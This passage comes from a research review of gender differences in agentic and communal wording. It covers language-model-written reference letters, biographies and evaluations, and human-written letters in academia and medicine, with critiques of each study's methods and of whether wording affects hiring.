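Wan and Chang's benchmark, Language Agency Bias Evaluation, covers more models and more kinds of text. It has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Every prompt states the person's name, race and gender, along with an age and occupation or an academic department. Wan and Chang ran the prompts three times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and on small models from Mistral and Meta. They also classified biographies and professor reviews that people had written. These are the shares of agentic sentences:

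| Text | Writer | Men | Women | Agency gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 68.9% | 63.8% | 5.1 |
| | ChatGPT | 42.5% | 38.3% | 4.2 |
| | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 52.5% | 5.4 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 52.0% | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | People | 78.8% | 77.8% | 0.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 36.1% | 32.8% | 3.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 39.5% | 4.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 35.7% | 5.8 |
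| Reference letters | ChatGPT | 57.9% | 53.3% | 4.7 |
| | Mistral 7B | 53.1% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | 55.5% | 4.7 |

All nine gaps for the models favor men and are similar in size. In a ten-sentence letter, a 5-point gap amounts to half a sentence.

Wan and Chang conclude that language models show more gender bias than people do, but the table supports this only for professor reviews. In biographies, human writing shows a larger gap than two of the three models do. They found no large public collection of human-written letters, so they substituted model-written letters from the 2023 study. The letter comparison is therefore between model-written letters based on a full biography and model-written letters based on a bare description.

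The models' reviews of professors differ from students' reviews much more than reviews of men differ from reviews of women. Students' reviews of male professors are 79% agentic, while the models' are 36% to 44% agentic. Training with a uniform preference for communal wording could produce this pattern. Some of the difference may also come from the classifier, which has no neutral label for the many sentences students write about exams and workload.

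The results by race show that a single gender gap can hide larger differences. In each of the 36 combinations of model, kind of text and racial group, women's texts were less agentic than men's. The gap ranged from 1.2 points for Black professors reviewed by ChatGPT to 11.1 points for Asian professors reviewed by Llama 3. Letters differed most between White men and women of color:

| Agentic share in reference letters | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
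|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9% | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| White women | 55.1% | 48.5% | 58.3% |
| Black men | 56.7% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Black women | 52.3% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Hispanic men | 57.6% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Hispanic women | 53.0% | 46.3% | 53.8% |

With Llama 3, the difference between White men and Black women is 10.2 points, twice the overall gap between men and women. Wan and Chang emphasize the low agency of texts about Black women, which have the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of model and text type. Texts about Hispanic women have the lowest share in the other four, including all three for Mistral.

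Wan and Chang also call Llama 3 the most biased model, but its high overall score comes mainly from racial bias, especially in professor reviews. On gender alone, Mistral's average score is slightly worse.

### Evaluations of teachers, students and employees

Evaluations matter as much as letters for promotion and pay, but researchers have studied them less. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write short student evaluations of instructors named "Mary Woods" and "John Woods" in six university subjects, with the instructor's gender stated in the prompt. GPT-4 used more words about support and approachability for Mary and more about entertainment for John. Huang connects this difference with communal and agentic language. Words about support and approachability fit the definition of communal language well, but an entertaining lecturer is not obviously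 pursuing individual goals, as the definition of agentic language requires. Because the study used only one name for each gender, it also can't separate the effect of gender from whatever else GPT-4 associates with "Mary" and "John".

Applicants might also have a chatbot write about them, for example in answers to job interview questions. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined such answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and found consistent gender differences that matched stereotypes and the gender that dominates each job.

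*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports a test of the feedback that newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, give on student essays. The researchers swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" and "she", and asked each model for feedback on both versions. They converted the feedback into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far apart the two sets were. Every model's feedback shifted by a small to medium amount. The distance between embeddings does not show whether the feedback became more agentic or communal.

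Employers' performance reviews are the largest gap in this research. The only analysis seems to be Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback*, a blog post by a company that sells software for writing job posts and feedback. Textio gave ChatGPT a job or a trait and recorded which pronouns it used. When the request described an "ambitious" employee, ChatGPT avoided gendered pronouns 70% of the time, wrote "he" 20% of the time and "she" 10%. The employee's job affected the pronouns more than the trait did.

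Textio's finding suggests that ChatGPT associated ambition with men, but a manager who asks for a review already knows the employee's gender. A useful audit would give a model the same list of an employee's results under a man's and a woman's name, and compare how agentic the two reviews are. The list should sometimes include mediocre and poor results, because reviews can criticize an employee for being too aggressive or too quiet, while reference letters are almost always positive. A stereotype could affect the criticism more than the praise.

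### Newer models

The best evidence on letters from a newer chatbot comes from *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026), a study by surgeons at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote 30 detailed descriptions of applicants for training in orthopedic surgery and the applicants' relationships with the letter writer. In October 2025, they entered each description into ChatGPT-5 twice, once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric", and counted the agentic and communal words in the letters using the same lists as Kaplan and colleagues.

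Agentic words made up 2.15% of the letters about Eric and 2.11% of those about Hannah. Communal words made up 0.88% and 0.86%. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. The letters about Hannah did contain significantly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "can", and words about communication. When the researchers replaced both names with "Alex" and varied only the pronouns, these three differences disappeared, but the letters about women now contained more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal".

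Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain subtle but systematic gender differences, although their results are close to what chance would produce. Apart from the two categories of gendered words, they made 30 comparisons in each of two analyses and counted any *p*-value below 0.05 as significant. If gender had no effect, one would expect about three of the 60 comparisons to be significant by chance. They found four, none of which appeared in both analyses.

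The null result also has limits, because it can rule out a large gap in this kind of letter but not one as small as the early audits found. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.53 standard deviations, about twice the size of the difference that Wan and colleagues found in 2023. The averages and the *p*-value for agentic words imply, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a difference in Eric's favor of more than about one agentic word per 300-word letter is unlikely.

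*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, September 2026), a larger study of German résumés, also found no consistent difference between men and women across the models it tested. Leininger and colleagues combined each of 30 real, anonymous questionnaires from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 turned each combination into a résumé with a short personal profile and an excerpt from a cover letter. Each model produced 1,200 résumés, and only the name supplied varied for any one questionnaire. Leininger and colleagues then compared the résumés using German lists of agentic and communal words.

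After the researchers deleted the names from the résumés and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, a simple classifier trained on the remaining words could still often guess the gender of the name. It was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini and 67% for the middle-sized Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The same method could barely tell résumés for German names from those for Turkish names.

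The main clue to an applicant's gender was the word the models chose for a specialist. German has a masculine word, *Fachmann*, a feminine one, *Fachfrau*, and a neutral one, *Fachkraft*. The models tended to use *Fachkraft* for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred the gendered form and Gemini preferred *Profi* ("pro"). The researchers had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into one form, but the choice between that form and *Fachkraft* was still visible. None of these words describes an applicant's drive or warmth. Only the Qwen model gave a more familiar clue, using *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") more often for men.

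Men's and women's résumés can use equally agentic language and still reveal gender to any program that scores them. A reward model that scored the masculine German noun *Fachmann* higher than the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* would favor men even if it did not reward agentic language. English has fewer such word pairs, so the effect may be weaker in English.

Newer models still treat men and women differently in other kinds of writing. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports stereotypical gender differences in persuasive messages from all 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. This finding doesn't contradict the null results for recommendation letters, because persuasive messages have a different purpose, but it makes it less likely that developers have removed gendered wording altogether.

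### Why the results differ

The audits differ in several ways at once:

| Audit | Information in the prompt | How the prompt shows gender | Measure | Agentic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, short prompts | Age and occupation | Name and stated gender | Word lists | More for men |
| Wan and colleagues, biographies | Full biography | Name and gendered words | Classifier | More for men |
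| Kaplan and colleagues | Purpose of the letter | Name | Word lists | Depends on the request |
| Wan and Chang | Race, and age and occupation or department | Name and stated gender | Classifier | More for men |
| Mao and colleagues | Detailed description | Name and pronouns, or pronouns alone | Word lists | No difference |
| Leininger and colleagues | Detailed questionnaire | Name | Word lists | No consistent difference |

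Detailed prompts probably reduce the gap. When a prompt describes Kelly only as a 22-year-old student, the model has to make up the rest of her letter and can draw on stereotypes to do so. With Wan and Chang's classifier, the gap was 2.3 points in letters based on biographies and 4.7 to 5.4 points in letters based on short descriptions. This comparison is rough because the models and occupations also differed, so detail may not explain the whole difference. Another classifier-based study, *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), reports a gap of only 1.9 points for essays about people's biographies under a neutral prompt.

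Stating the applicant's gender may increase the gap. A request for a letter about "a 30 year old White male chef" is unusual, and a chatbot could reasonably respond as if the user wants these facts to matter. Names are a weaker signal, perhaps too weak to affect some tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which language models evaluated job applicants, loan applicants and medical triage patients who differed only by name. None of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the models to rank the applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. But the experiment tested decisions, and a model could make the same decision about two people while describing them differently.

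The choice of measure could explain the null results by itself. Both of the 2026 audits that found no difference used word lists, which miss many agentic sentences. Classifiers, on the other hand, can find a difference that isn't there. If a classifier has learned that sentences with "she" are more often communal, it will report an agency gap even in otherwise identical letters. Even a slight bias would matter, because the gaps are only 2 to 6 points. Researchers can check for it by swapping the pronouns in every sentence and classifying it again.

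The age of the model is therefore only one of several possible explanations for the null results. Researchers could tell these explanations apart with little effort by giving the same prompts to an old and a new model and applying both measures to all the letters. Kaplan and colleagues have published their 1,400 letters, so a first step could be to run a sentence classifier on those. No published audit of letters seems to cover a model released in 2026.

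### Whether reward training causes the gap

None of these audits can show whether an agency gap comes from reward training, because each examines only the finished model. Take the gap in ChatGPT's letters in Wan and Chang's benchmark, with agentic shares of 57.9% for men and 53.3% for women. This is a gap of 4.7 points, or 0.19 in log-odds. Under the formula for the trained policy, very different starting points could lead to the same letters:

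| Men before reward training | Women before reward training | Gap in points | Log-odds gap | What reward training did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.9% | 53.3% | 4.7 | 0.19 | Nothing |
| 84.6% | 82.0% | 2.6 | 0.19 | Favored communal wording fourfold for everyone |
| 55.6% | 55.6% | 0 | 0 | Created the whole gap through a gender-dependent preference |
| 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 | 0.41 | Halved the gap through the opposite gender-dependent preference |

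All four histories are invented, but none is far-fetched. With β at 1, a gender-dependent preference of 0.19 would be enough to create the whole gap. Demir and colleagues measured 0.29 in a public reward model, although their figure includes all differences between answers for men and women, not just agentic wording.

In the 2023 audit, ChatGPT and Alpaca showed agency gaps of almost the same size, 0.27 and 0.26 standard deviations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with a reward model, but Alpaca's developers had only trained theirs to imitate 52,000 example answers. An agency gap can evidently arise in a model that has had no reward training of its own. Reward training may still have contributed to Alpaca's gap, because its examples came from an OpenAI model that had been through such training.

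Studies that compare versions of a model on other tasks suggest that both pretraining and later training contribute to gender bias. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traces how a vision-language model processes pictures of people at work. In the model's last layers, the signal for "female" fades for stereotypically female occupations, while the signal for "male" persists for stereotypically male ones. This asymmetry was present in the pretrained version and stronger in the instruction-tuned version.

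*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models generally match people's associations between gender and physical traits better than their pretrained versions do. Where those associations are stereotypes, a closer match can make the model more stereotypical.

Newer models sometimes seem to reverse the overall gender leaning of older ones. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), GPT-2 XL, an old model with no reward training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist, while versions of GPT-4o wrote more about women. The paper suggests that fine-tuning and training on human feedback caused the change. Mao and colleagues similarly suggest that later training may have reduced the bias in ChatGPT's letters. Both explanations are plausible, but GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

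Even comparing the pretrained and finished versions of one model would not isolate the effect of the reward, because developers usually train a model to imitate good answers before they train it on preferences, and either step could change how it writes about women. Ovalle and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of text about transgender people by testing a model after each step. If they had compared only the first and last versions, they could have blamed preference training for an increase that came mostly from the imitation step.

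The same design would work for letters. A researcher needs a model whose developer has published copies from just before and just after preference training, as the Allen Institute for AI has done for its Tülu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1. The researcher would give both copies the same facts about each applicant and compare the agentic shares for men and women. A change in the log-odds gap between men and women would suggest a gender-dependent preference, while a change in the shares without a change in that gap would suggest a uniform one.

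The comparison needs many letters because the effect may be small. If the agentic share has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across letters, a researcher would need about 4,000 letters for men and 4,000 for women from each copy to measure the change in the gap with a standard error of half a point. Reusing the same applicants in all four groups would reduce that number, and a computer can write the letters in about a day.

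Researchers could also use Tülu 3 to check the cause directly. Its developers trained it on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so researchers could calculate the implicit reward from the two copies, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma. They could then score agentic and communal sentences about men and women to see whether the differences in reward match the change in the letters.

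## Human-written letters and evaluations: how wording differs and whether it affects selection

An agency gap in a chatbot's letters can hurt women's job prospects only if readers respond to the wording. Nearly all the evidence about such readers comes from human-written letters and evaluations. Psychologists, economists and doctors have analyzed tens of thousands of these and disagree about how the wording differs for men and women, but few have tested whether the wording affects who is selected.

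### A psychology department's letters

Madera and colleagues studied both questions with the same 624 letters, written about 194 people who had applied for eight junior posts in the psychology department of a research university in the southern United States between 1998 and 2006. They counted the agentic and communal words in each letter and compared letters about men with letters about women, controlling for the position, years in graduate school, years of postdoctoral work, honors, courses taught, publications and first-author publications.

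Letters about women contained more communal adjectives, and letters about men contained more agentic ones. Each difference had a standardized coefficient of 0.16, which is about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly one adjective per 1,000 words. The gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023 was similar, at 0.27 standard deviations, although the measures differ. Letters about women also contained more words about other people, but a broader count of words about thinking, acting and achieving showed no difference.

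The controls make it unlikely that men received more agentic adjectives just because they had published more. A résumé contains much less evidence of warmth, so Madera and colleagues could not rule out that the women really were more communal.

Word counts are also only loosely related to a letter's meaning. Three people who did not know the hypotheses rated how agentic and how communal each description was. Their ratings correlated at 0.17 with the number of agentic adjectives and at 0.19 with the number of communal ones, so the counts explain less than 4% of the variation in the ratings.

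### Whether communal words lower an applicant's chances

In the second study, six psychology professors rated the letters as if they were hiring an assistant professor. Each read 125 letters, including 25 that all six read. The researchers had removed the names of people and schools and replaced pronouns with "he/she". The professors answered four questions, such as how likely they would be to hire the candidate, on a nine-point scale.

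A letter that was one standard deviation more communal than average received a rating 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. More agentic letters did not receive significantly higher ratings. The number of publications, which the professors could learn only from the letters, predicted ratings better than either kind of wording. Men's ratings were not significantly higher than women's.

One can still estimate how much communal wording might have disadvantaged the women. In the researchers' path model, the coefficient from gender to communal wording is 0.28 and the one from communal wording to hireability is 0.26. Their product implies a disadvantage of about 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on the nine-point scale.

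This estimate assumes that communal wording caused the lower ratings, but the study shows only a correlation. The professors read real letters, not versions of the same letter that differed only in wording. Applicants with more communal letters had fewer publications and less postdoctoral experience. The researchers controlled for the number of publications but not for their quality, and a recommender with little to say about an applicant's research may write more about how pleasant she is.

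The communal score also partly measures what an applicant studies. It combines communal adjectives with social words such as "family", "children" and "babies", so a letter about a developmental psychologist can score as communal even if it describes only her experiments. *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2021) found the word "family" about three times as often in social science letters about women as in those about men, overwhelmingly because of the women's research topics. Controlling for the position reduces this problem, but applicants for the same position can still study different topics.

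Hiding the applicants' gender ensured that the professors could not simply prefer men, but it also means the study can't show whether they would react differently to "kind" in a letter about a woman. The study measures the readers' equivalent of a uniform preference, one that doesn't depend on the applicant's gender.

There is better evidence that expressing doubt about an applicant can do harm. *Why so Few, Still?* describes research on letters for assistant professors in which a single sentence of doubt in an otherwise positive letter lowered evaluations of the applicant's competence. Letters about women contained more of these sentences, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." The result doesn't show that communal praise such as "She is kind and helpful" has the same effect, because such praise isn't openly lukewarm.

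### Letters in medicine and the natural sciences

Many studies of letters also count "standout" words, which are superlatives such as "outstanding", and "grindstone" words, which praise hard work. Bernstein and colleagues review earlier studies with quite different results:

| Letters for | Number of letters | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical faculty, mid-1990s | About 300 | Twice as many expressions of doubt about women, and more frequent praise of their effort |
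| Chemistry and biochemistry faculty | 886 | More superlatives for men; no difference in praise of effort |
| Trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery | 763 | More communal words for women; no difference in superlatives or doubts |
| Postdoctoral researchers in geoscience | 1,224 | Women half as likely to receive an excellent letter |
| Trainees in emergency medicine | 237 | More words about both ability and teamwork for women |
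| Trainees in orthopedic surgery | 2,834 | Minor differences that favored women |

The letters for medical faculty contain some of the largest gender gaps in wording. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* reports that the words "accomplishment" and "achievement" occurred in 13% of letters for men and 3% of letters for women. But all these letters were for doctors who got the job, so they can't show whether the wording affected selection.

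Two systematic reviews of medical letters reach opposite conclusions. *Gender bias in reference letters for residency and academic medicine* (Khan, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2023) covered 16 studies and 12,738 letters. Of the 11 studies that compared gendered adjectives, seven found a significant difference, and in six of those, women were more likely to get communal adjectives and men agentic ones. Counting studies this way gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the difference. The review also gives "exceptional" as an example of an agentic adjective, although the word is closer to general praise.

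Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues (2024), in *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation*, reviewed eight orthopedic surgery studies covering 18,987 letters. They found no evidence of bias against women, and most of the studies that examined word choice found somewhat stronger wording for women. They also found severe grade inflation. In the two studies that counted top-10% ratings, letter writers gave them to 36% and 42% of applicants. Readers who can't learn much from such ratings might pay more attention to small differences in wording or stop taking letters seriously.

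Differences in specialty could explain some of the disagreement between the two reviews. *Systematic review of specialist selection methods with implications for diversity* lists a pediatric surgery study in which letters for women contained more communal phrases, and a transplant surgery study in which letters for men contained more agentic terms. Each study came from a single training program.

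The format of the letter may also matter. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* reports minimal gender differences in emergency medicine, where letter writers answer set questions within a word limit. It also describes a comparison of two formats in ear, nose and throat surgery. Writers using the standardized format mentioned women's appearance less often and called women "bright" more often, but some differences remained, such as describing women as "team players" more often.

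A third possible reason is that letters have changed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* summarizes a review by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who concluded from data for 2000 to 2020 that women in academic science are as likely as men to receive strong letters. In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci and Williams (2026) argue more broadly that larger, stronger studies have nullified many claims of bias against women, but that the claims continue to circulate. However, equally strong letters can still differ in content, with one recommending a woman for her patience with students and another recommending a man for his original ideas.

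### Particle physics and social science

Bernstein and colleagues, including Ceci and Williams, compared 1,161 letters for physics positions at Fermilab, an American national laboratory, with 1,045 letters for psychology and sociology posts at Cornell University. Women earn fewer than 15% of doctorates in experimental particle physics but more than 60% in the two social sciences. If letters are more biased in fields with fewer women, the physics letters should show more bias.

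Standard word lists did not show this. The table gives the average percentage of words in each letter that were agentic or communal:

| Field and letter writers | Agentic, men | Agentic, women | Communal, men | Communal, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, male writers | 1.42% | 1.36% | 1.20% | 1.25% |
| Physics, female writers | 1.45% | 1.47% | 1.24% | 1.20% |
| Social science, male writers | 1.07% | 1.09% | 1.17% | 1.20% |
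| Social science, female writers | 1.15% | 1.09% | 1.29% | 1.32% |

None of the gaps between men and women is statistically significant, and all are smaller than one word per 1,000. But the physics sample is too small to rule out a gap like the one in the psychology department's letters. The standard errors are consistent with male physicists using up to about 1.5 more agentic words per 1,000 for men than for women.

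Male physicists used more grindstone words, such as "hardworking", about women than about men. Other researchers have interpreted this as a backhanded compliment. But physicists used these words roughly 30% more often than social scientists did, for both men and women, and they could well be sincere praise in a field where hundreds of people may work on one experiment.

Bernstein and colleagues suspected that word lists hide differences that cancel out, for example if writers call men "innovative" and women "creative". They therefore started from the letters instead, and found 405 words that occurred at different rates in letters about men and women. A physicist and a social scientist, who didn't know which gender each word was used for more often, chose the 63 that expressed support for a candidate. The researchers then grouped each word with related forms, such as "talent" and "talented",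 and compared how many letters contained at least one word from each group.

In physics, 11 word groups differed significantly in frequency between letters about men and letters about women, and nine of them were more common in letters about men. "Talent" and related words appeared in 28% of letters about men and 21% of letters about women, "intellectual" and related words in 13% and 5%, and "physicist" in 51% and 37%. One of the two exceptions was "brilliant", which appeared in 9% of letters about women and 3% of letters about men.

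In social science, 12 of 16 word groups were more common in letters about women, including agentic words about leadership, ambition and initiative. But "science" and related words appeared in 54% of letters about men and 47% of letters about women.

These results are weaker than they first appear. Bernstein and colleagues report that splits of nine to two and 12 to four would each occur by chance less than 3% of the time, but those are the probabilities of exactly these splits. The usual test counts every split at least this lopsided, in either direction, which gives 6.5% for physics and 7.7% for social science. The physics letters also cover only 39 women. The search is a good way to find words worth testing, but it doesn't establish that physicists praise men more.

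### Effort and ability in economics

The economics job market offers larger samples. Candidates usually send the same letters to most employers, so one department's files cover much of the market. *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2023) analyzed almost 12,000 letters about more than 3,700 candidates who applied to a British university between 2017 and 2021. It concentrated on the end of each letter, where the writer sums up the candidate.

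Letters about women contained more words about effort, such as "hardworking" and "determined", and in some analyses fewer words about ability. These differences persisted when Eberhardt and colleagues compared the same person's letters about men and women. The differences were smaller among writers with more experience recommending women. In *Women in economics*, Baltrunaite, Casarico and Rizzica used a different method to study ten cohorts of applicants to two other institutions. Eberhardt and colleagues say the results confirm their own findings.

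A classifier that labels each sentence as either agentic or communal would probably label both "extremely hardworking" and "bright and creative" as agentic, because hard work serves individual goals. A letter that praises a woman's effort could then get the same agency score as one that praises a man's talent, so the audits of chatbots' letters could have missed this difference.

In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (2025), Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues sorted 8,624 of these letters by what they emphasize. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to receive a letter that emphasized ability and 2 to 3 points more likely to receive one that emphasized effort. Senior writers accounted for most of the gap.

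The emphasis was also associated with different career outcomes. Among candidates whose letters emphasized neither quality, women were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than men to get a job at one of the world's top 200 economics institutions. Letters that emphasized effort were associated with a drop of about 14 percentage points for women relative to men, which eliminated this advantage. Letters that emphasized ability showed no such gender difference. As with the psychology letters, differences between candidates could explain both the wording and the outcome, so Hochleitner and colleagues also ran experiments to test how readers respond to women's agency.

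### Performance reviews and teaching evaluations

Most employees depend more on performance reviews than on reference letters, but companies rarely let outsiders read their reviews. Military evaluations are a partial substitute. The Institute for Gender and the Economy describes a 2019 study in which David G. Smith and colleagues analyzed 4,344 anonymous leadership assessments of students at the US Naval Academy. Evaluators chose from a fixed list of 44 positive and 45 negative traits.

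Evaluators assigned as many positive traits to women as to men, but they chose different ones. They more often called women "compassionate", "enthusiastic" and "organized", and men "analytical", "competent" and "practical". Women also received more criticism. Of the 14 negative traits with a significant gender difference, evaluators chose 12 more often for women and only "arrogant" and "irresponsible" more often for men.

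Some of the criticisms of women describe a lack of agency ("passive" and "indecisive"), and others describe a lack of communion ("selfish" and "opportunistic"). The Institute for Gender and the Economy interprets most of these traits as feminine stereotypes, but "selfish" contradicts the stereotype of women as communal. Evaluators may have noticed selfishness more in women because they expect women to be unselfish.

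The fixed list makes the assessments easy to compare, but the students' performance may still have differed, so the study can't separate biased evaluators from real differences in behavior. It also doesn't show whether the chosen traits affected anyone's career.

*Examining Gender-Based Differences in Quantitative Ratings and Narrative Comments in Faculty Assessments*, by Hane, Lee and colleagues, analyzes 2,164 comments by medical trainees about 384 doctors who taught them at the University of Minnesota. Female teachers received 17% fewer words about ability and assertiveness than male teachers, and about the same number of communal words. The trainee's gender mattered more, since female trainees used over a third more words of both kinds than male trainees.

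Part of the 17% gap could come from a higher share of surgeons among the male teachers. The list of ability words includes "operate" and "surgical skill", and "operate" was one of the words most typical of comments about men. The researchers' model accounts for the gender of the trainee and the teacher but not for the department.

### Role congruity and backlash

Madera and colleagues expected communal wording to hurt applicants because people think of research as an agentic job. They drew on Madeline Heilman's "lack of fit" model, in which people expect someone to do badly when their apparent traits don't match the job. Role congruity theory, which Alice Eagly and Steven Karau proposed in 2002, applies a similar idea to leadership and adds a second obstacle for women. A woman who shows the agency that leadership seems to require departs from how people think women should behave, and they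 may dislike her for it. Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick call this backlash.

If readers doubt that a woman is agentic enough, an agentic sentence in her letter should help her at least as much as it would help a man, because readers learn something they did not already assume. If there is strong backlash against women who seem agentic, the same sentence should help her less than it would help a man, or even harm her. In that case, training a chatbot to write equally agentic letters for everyone would leave women at a disadvantage.

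The experiments by Hochleitner and colleagues come closest to testing this. They showed 514 academic economists the profile of a candidate called either Julia or Thomas, with three possible closing paragraphs for a reference letter. The paragraphs were identical except for three sentences, which emphasized ability, emphasized effort or were neutral. The economists chose the version most likely to make them invite the candidate to an interview.

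In a second experiment, 959 graduates recruited online each chose among three candidates of the same gender who had different letters. They earned more if the candidate they chose did well on a quiz.

| Readers | Candidate | Chose ability letter | Chose effort letter | Chose neutral letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists | Man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
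| Online graduates | Woman | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online graduates | Man | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

Readers clearly preferred praise of ability to praise of effort, and if anything more so in letters about women. The economists chose the ability letter 2.9 times as often as the effort letter for Julia and 2.2 times as often for Thomas. Online, the ratios were 2.2 for women and 1.7 for men. This gender difference is in the opposite direction from backlash, but the evidence for it is modest. The gender gap was statistically significant only for effort letters among the economists and only for ability letters online.

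The experiments also don't rule out backlash against other kinds of agency. The ability letter used phrases such as "bright and creative", and most Americans no longer think men are more intelligent than women, so praising a woman's intelligence doesn't violate a strong expectation. The experiments did not include words such as "forceful" or "dominant", which are on the agentic list of Madera and colleagues and might still provoke dislike.

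Letter writers may still treat praising a woman's ability as risky. Another 506 economists chose which of the three letters to send for Julia or Thomas. Overall, they treated the two alike. But those who did not know recent research on gender in economics were 14 percentage points less likely to choose the ability letter for Julia than for Thomas, while those who knew it were 13 points more likely. Hochleitner and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found a similar split online between people with and without stereotyped views about ability and effort.

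The online experiment also shows that merit alone did not determine the choice of letter. Writers knew how many of ten quiz questions their candidate had answered correctly, yet among those with stereotyped views, 69% chose the ability letter for a man with seven correct answers and 35% chose it for a woman with the same score. Most writers in both experiments chose the letter they believed would work best, and they underestimated how much the ability letter would help a woman.

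Experiments that change only the name do not consistently show that readers rate women lower. *Unravelling the gender productivity gap in science* combines 18 comparisons in which people evaluated identical résumés or scientific papers under a man's or a woman's name. The average difference was 0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.52. Bias did appear when the analysis excluded psychology studies. In the study by Hochleitner and colleagues, economists rated Julia about half a point higher than Thomas on a ten-point scale, whichever letter she had. These experiments test the effect of gender, so they cannot replace tests of wording.

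### Where communal wording helps

The lack-of-fit model implies that communal wording should help in jobs that seem to require warmth. The teaching evaluations offer some support. Hane and colleagues found that teachers described with more communal words also had higher overall teaching ratings, with a correlation of 0.23 for men and 0.22 for women. They report no such correlation for words about ability and assertiveness, but those words were associated with higher ratings as a role model for both men and women.

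Communal words were associated with higher role-model ratings for men (0.21) but not for women (0.00). Trainees may take warmth for granted in women and give men extra credit for it. But the difference is of borderline significance (*p* = 0.027 in a one-sided test and about 0.054 in the usual two-sided test), and it is one of many that the researchers examined.

These correlations show what trainees value in a teacher, but not how a promotion committee reacts to the comments, because the same trainee gave each comment and its rating. No published experiment seems to have varied agentic and communal sentences in letters for care jobs such as nursing, where the theory most clearly predicts an advantage for communal wording.

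### How large an effect the evidence supports

In academic psychology, the estimated disadvantage of 0.15 standard deviations would matter most when many people compete for few places. If ratings followed a normal distribution and a department interviewed the top 10% of men, 7.7% of women would meet the same cut-off. This assumes that communal wording caused all of the lower ratings, and the true effect could be zero. The estimate also comes from one department's letters and six readers.

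In economics, the average effect is probably smaller, even though readers' preferences are clearer. Women are at most about 3 percentage points more likely than men to receive a letter that emphasizes effort. If a woman with such letters is 14 points less likely to get a top-200 job, the additional letters lower women's average chance by about 0.4 points. For comparison, 28% of the candidates who found academic jobs got one at that level. This estimate is rough because it combines a gap between single letters with an outcome for a candidate's whole set of letters. The loss could be large for the women who receive such letters.

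We can't get a better estimate from the economics experiments, because they forced readers to choose between letters. Those choices show which letter readers prefer, but not how many more interviews it would get an applicant. When the economists rated each letter separately, the median rating was 9 out of 10 for all three, so the wording might rarely decide whether such a strong candidate gets an interview.

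There is no estimate of how wording affects selection in particle physics, because Bernstein and colleagues studied how people write letters, not how committees read them. They consider it highly unlikely that biased letters are the main reason for the shortage of women in the field.

Studies in medicine cover many more letters but provide hardly more evidence on selection. Only one of the 16 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed looked at whether applicants succeeded. Men did better in that study, but that alone does not show that wording was the cause. In orthopedic surgery, where the wording tends to be slightly stronger for women, any effect of wording would more likely favor women.

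## Job advertisements and automated job matching

The wording of a job advertisement can affect who applies. In experiments, women rate jobs as less appealing when the advertisement uses masculine words, but studies of real job seekers have found much smaller effects, or none. Language models that match people to jobs may also respond to the wording before a woman sees the advertisement.

### Gendered words in real advertisements

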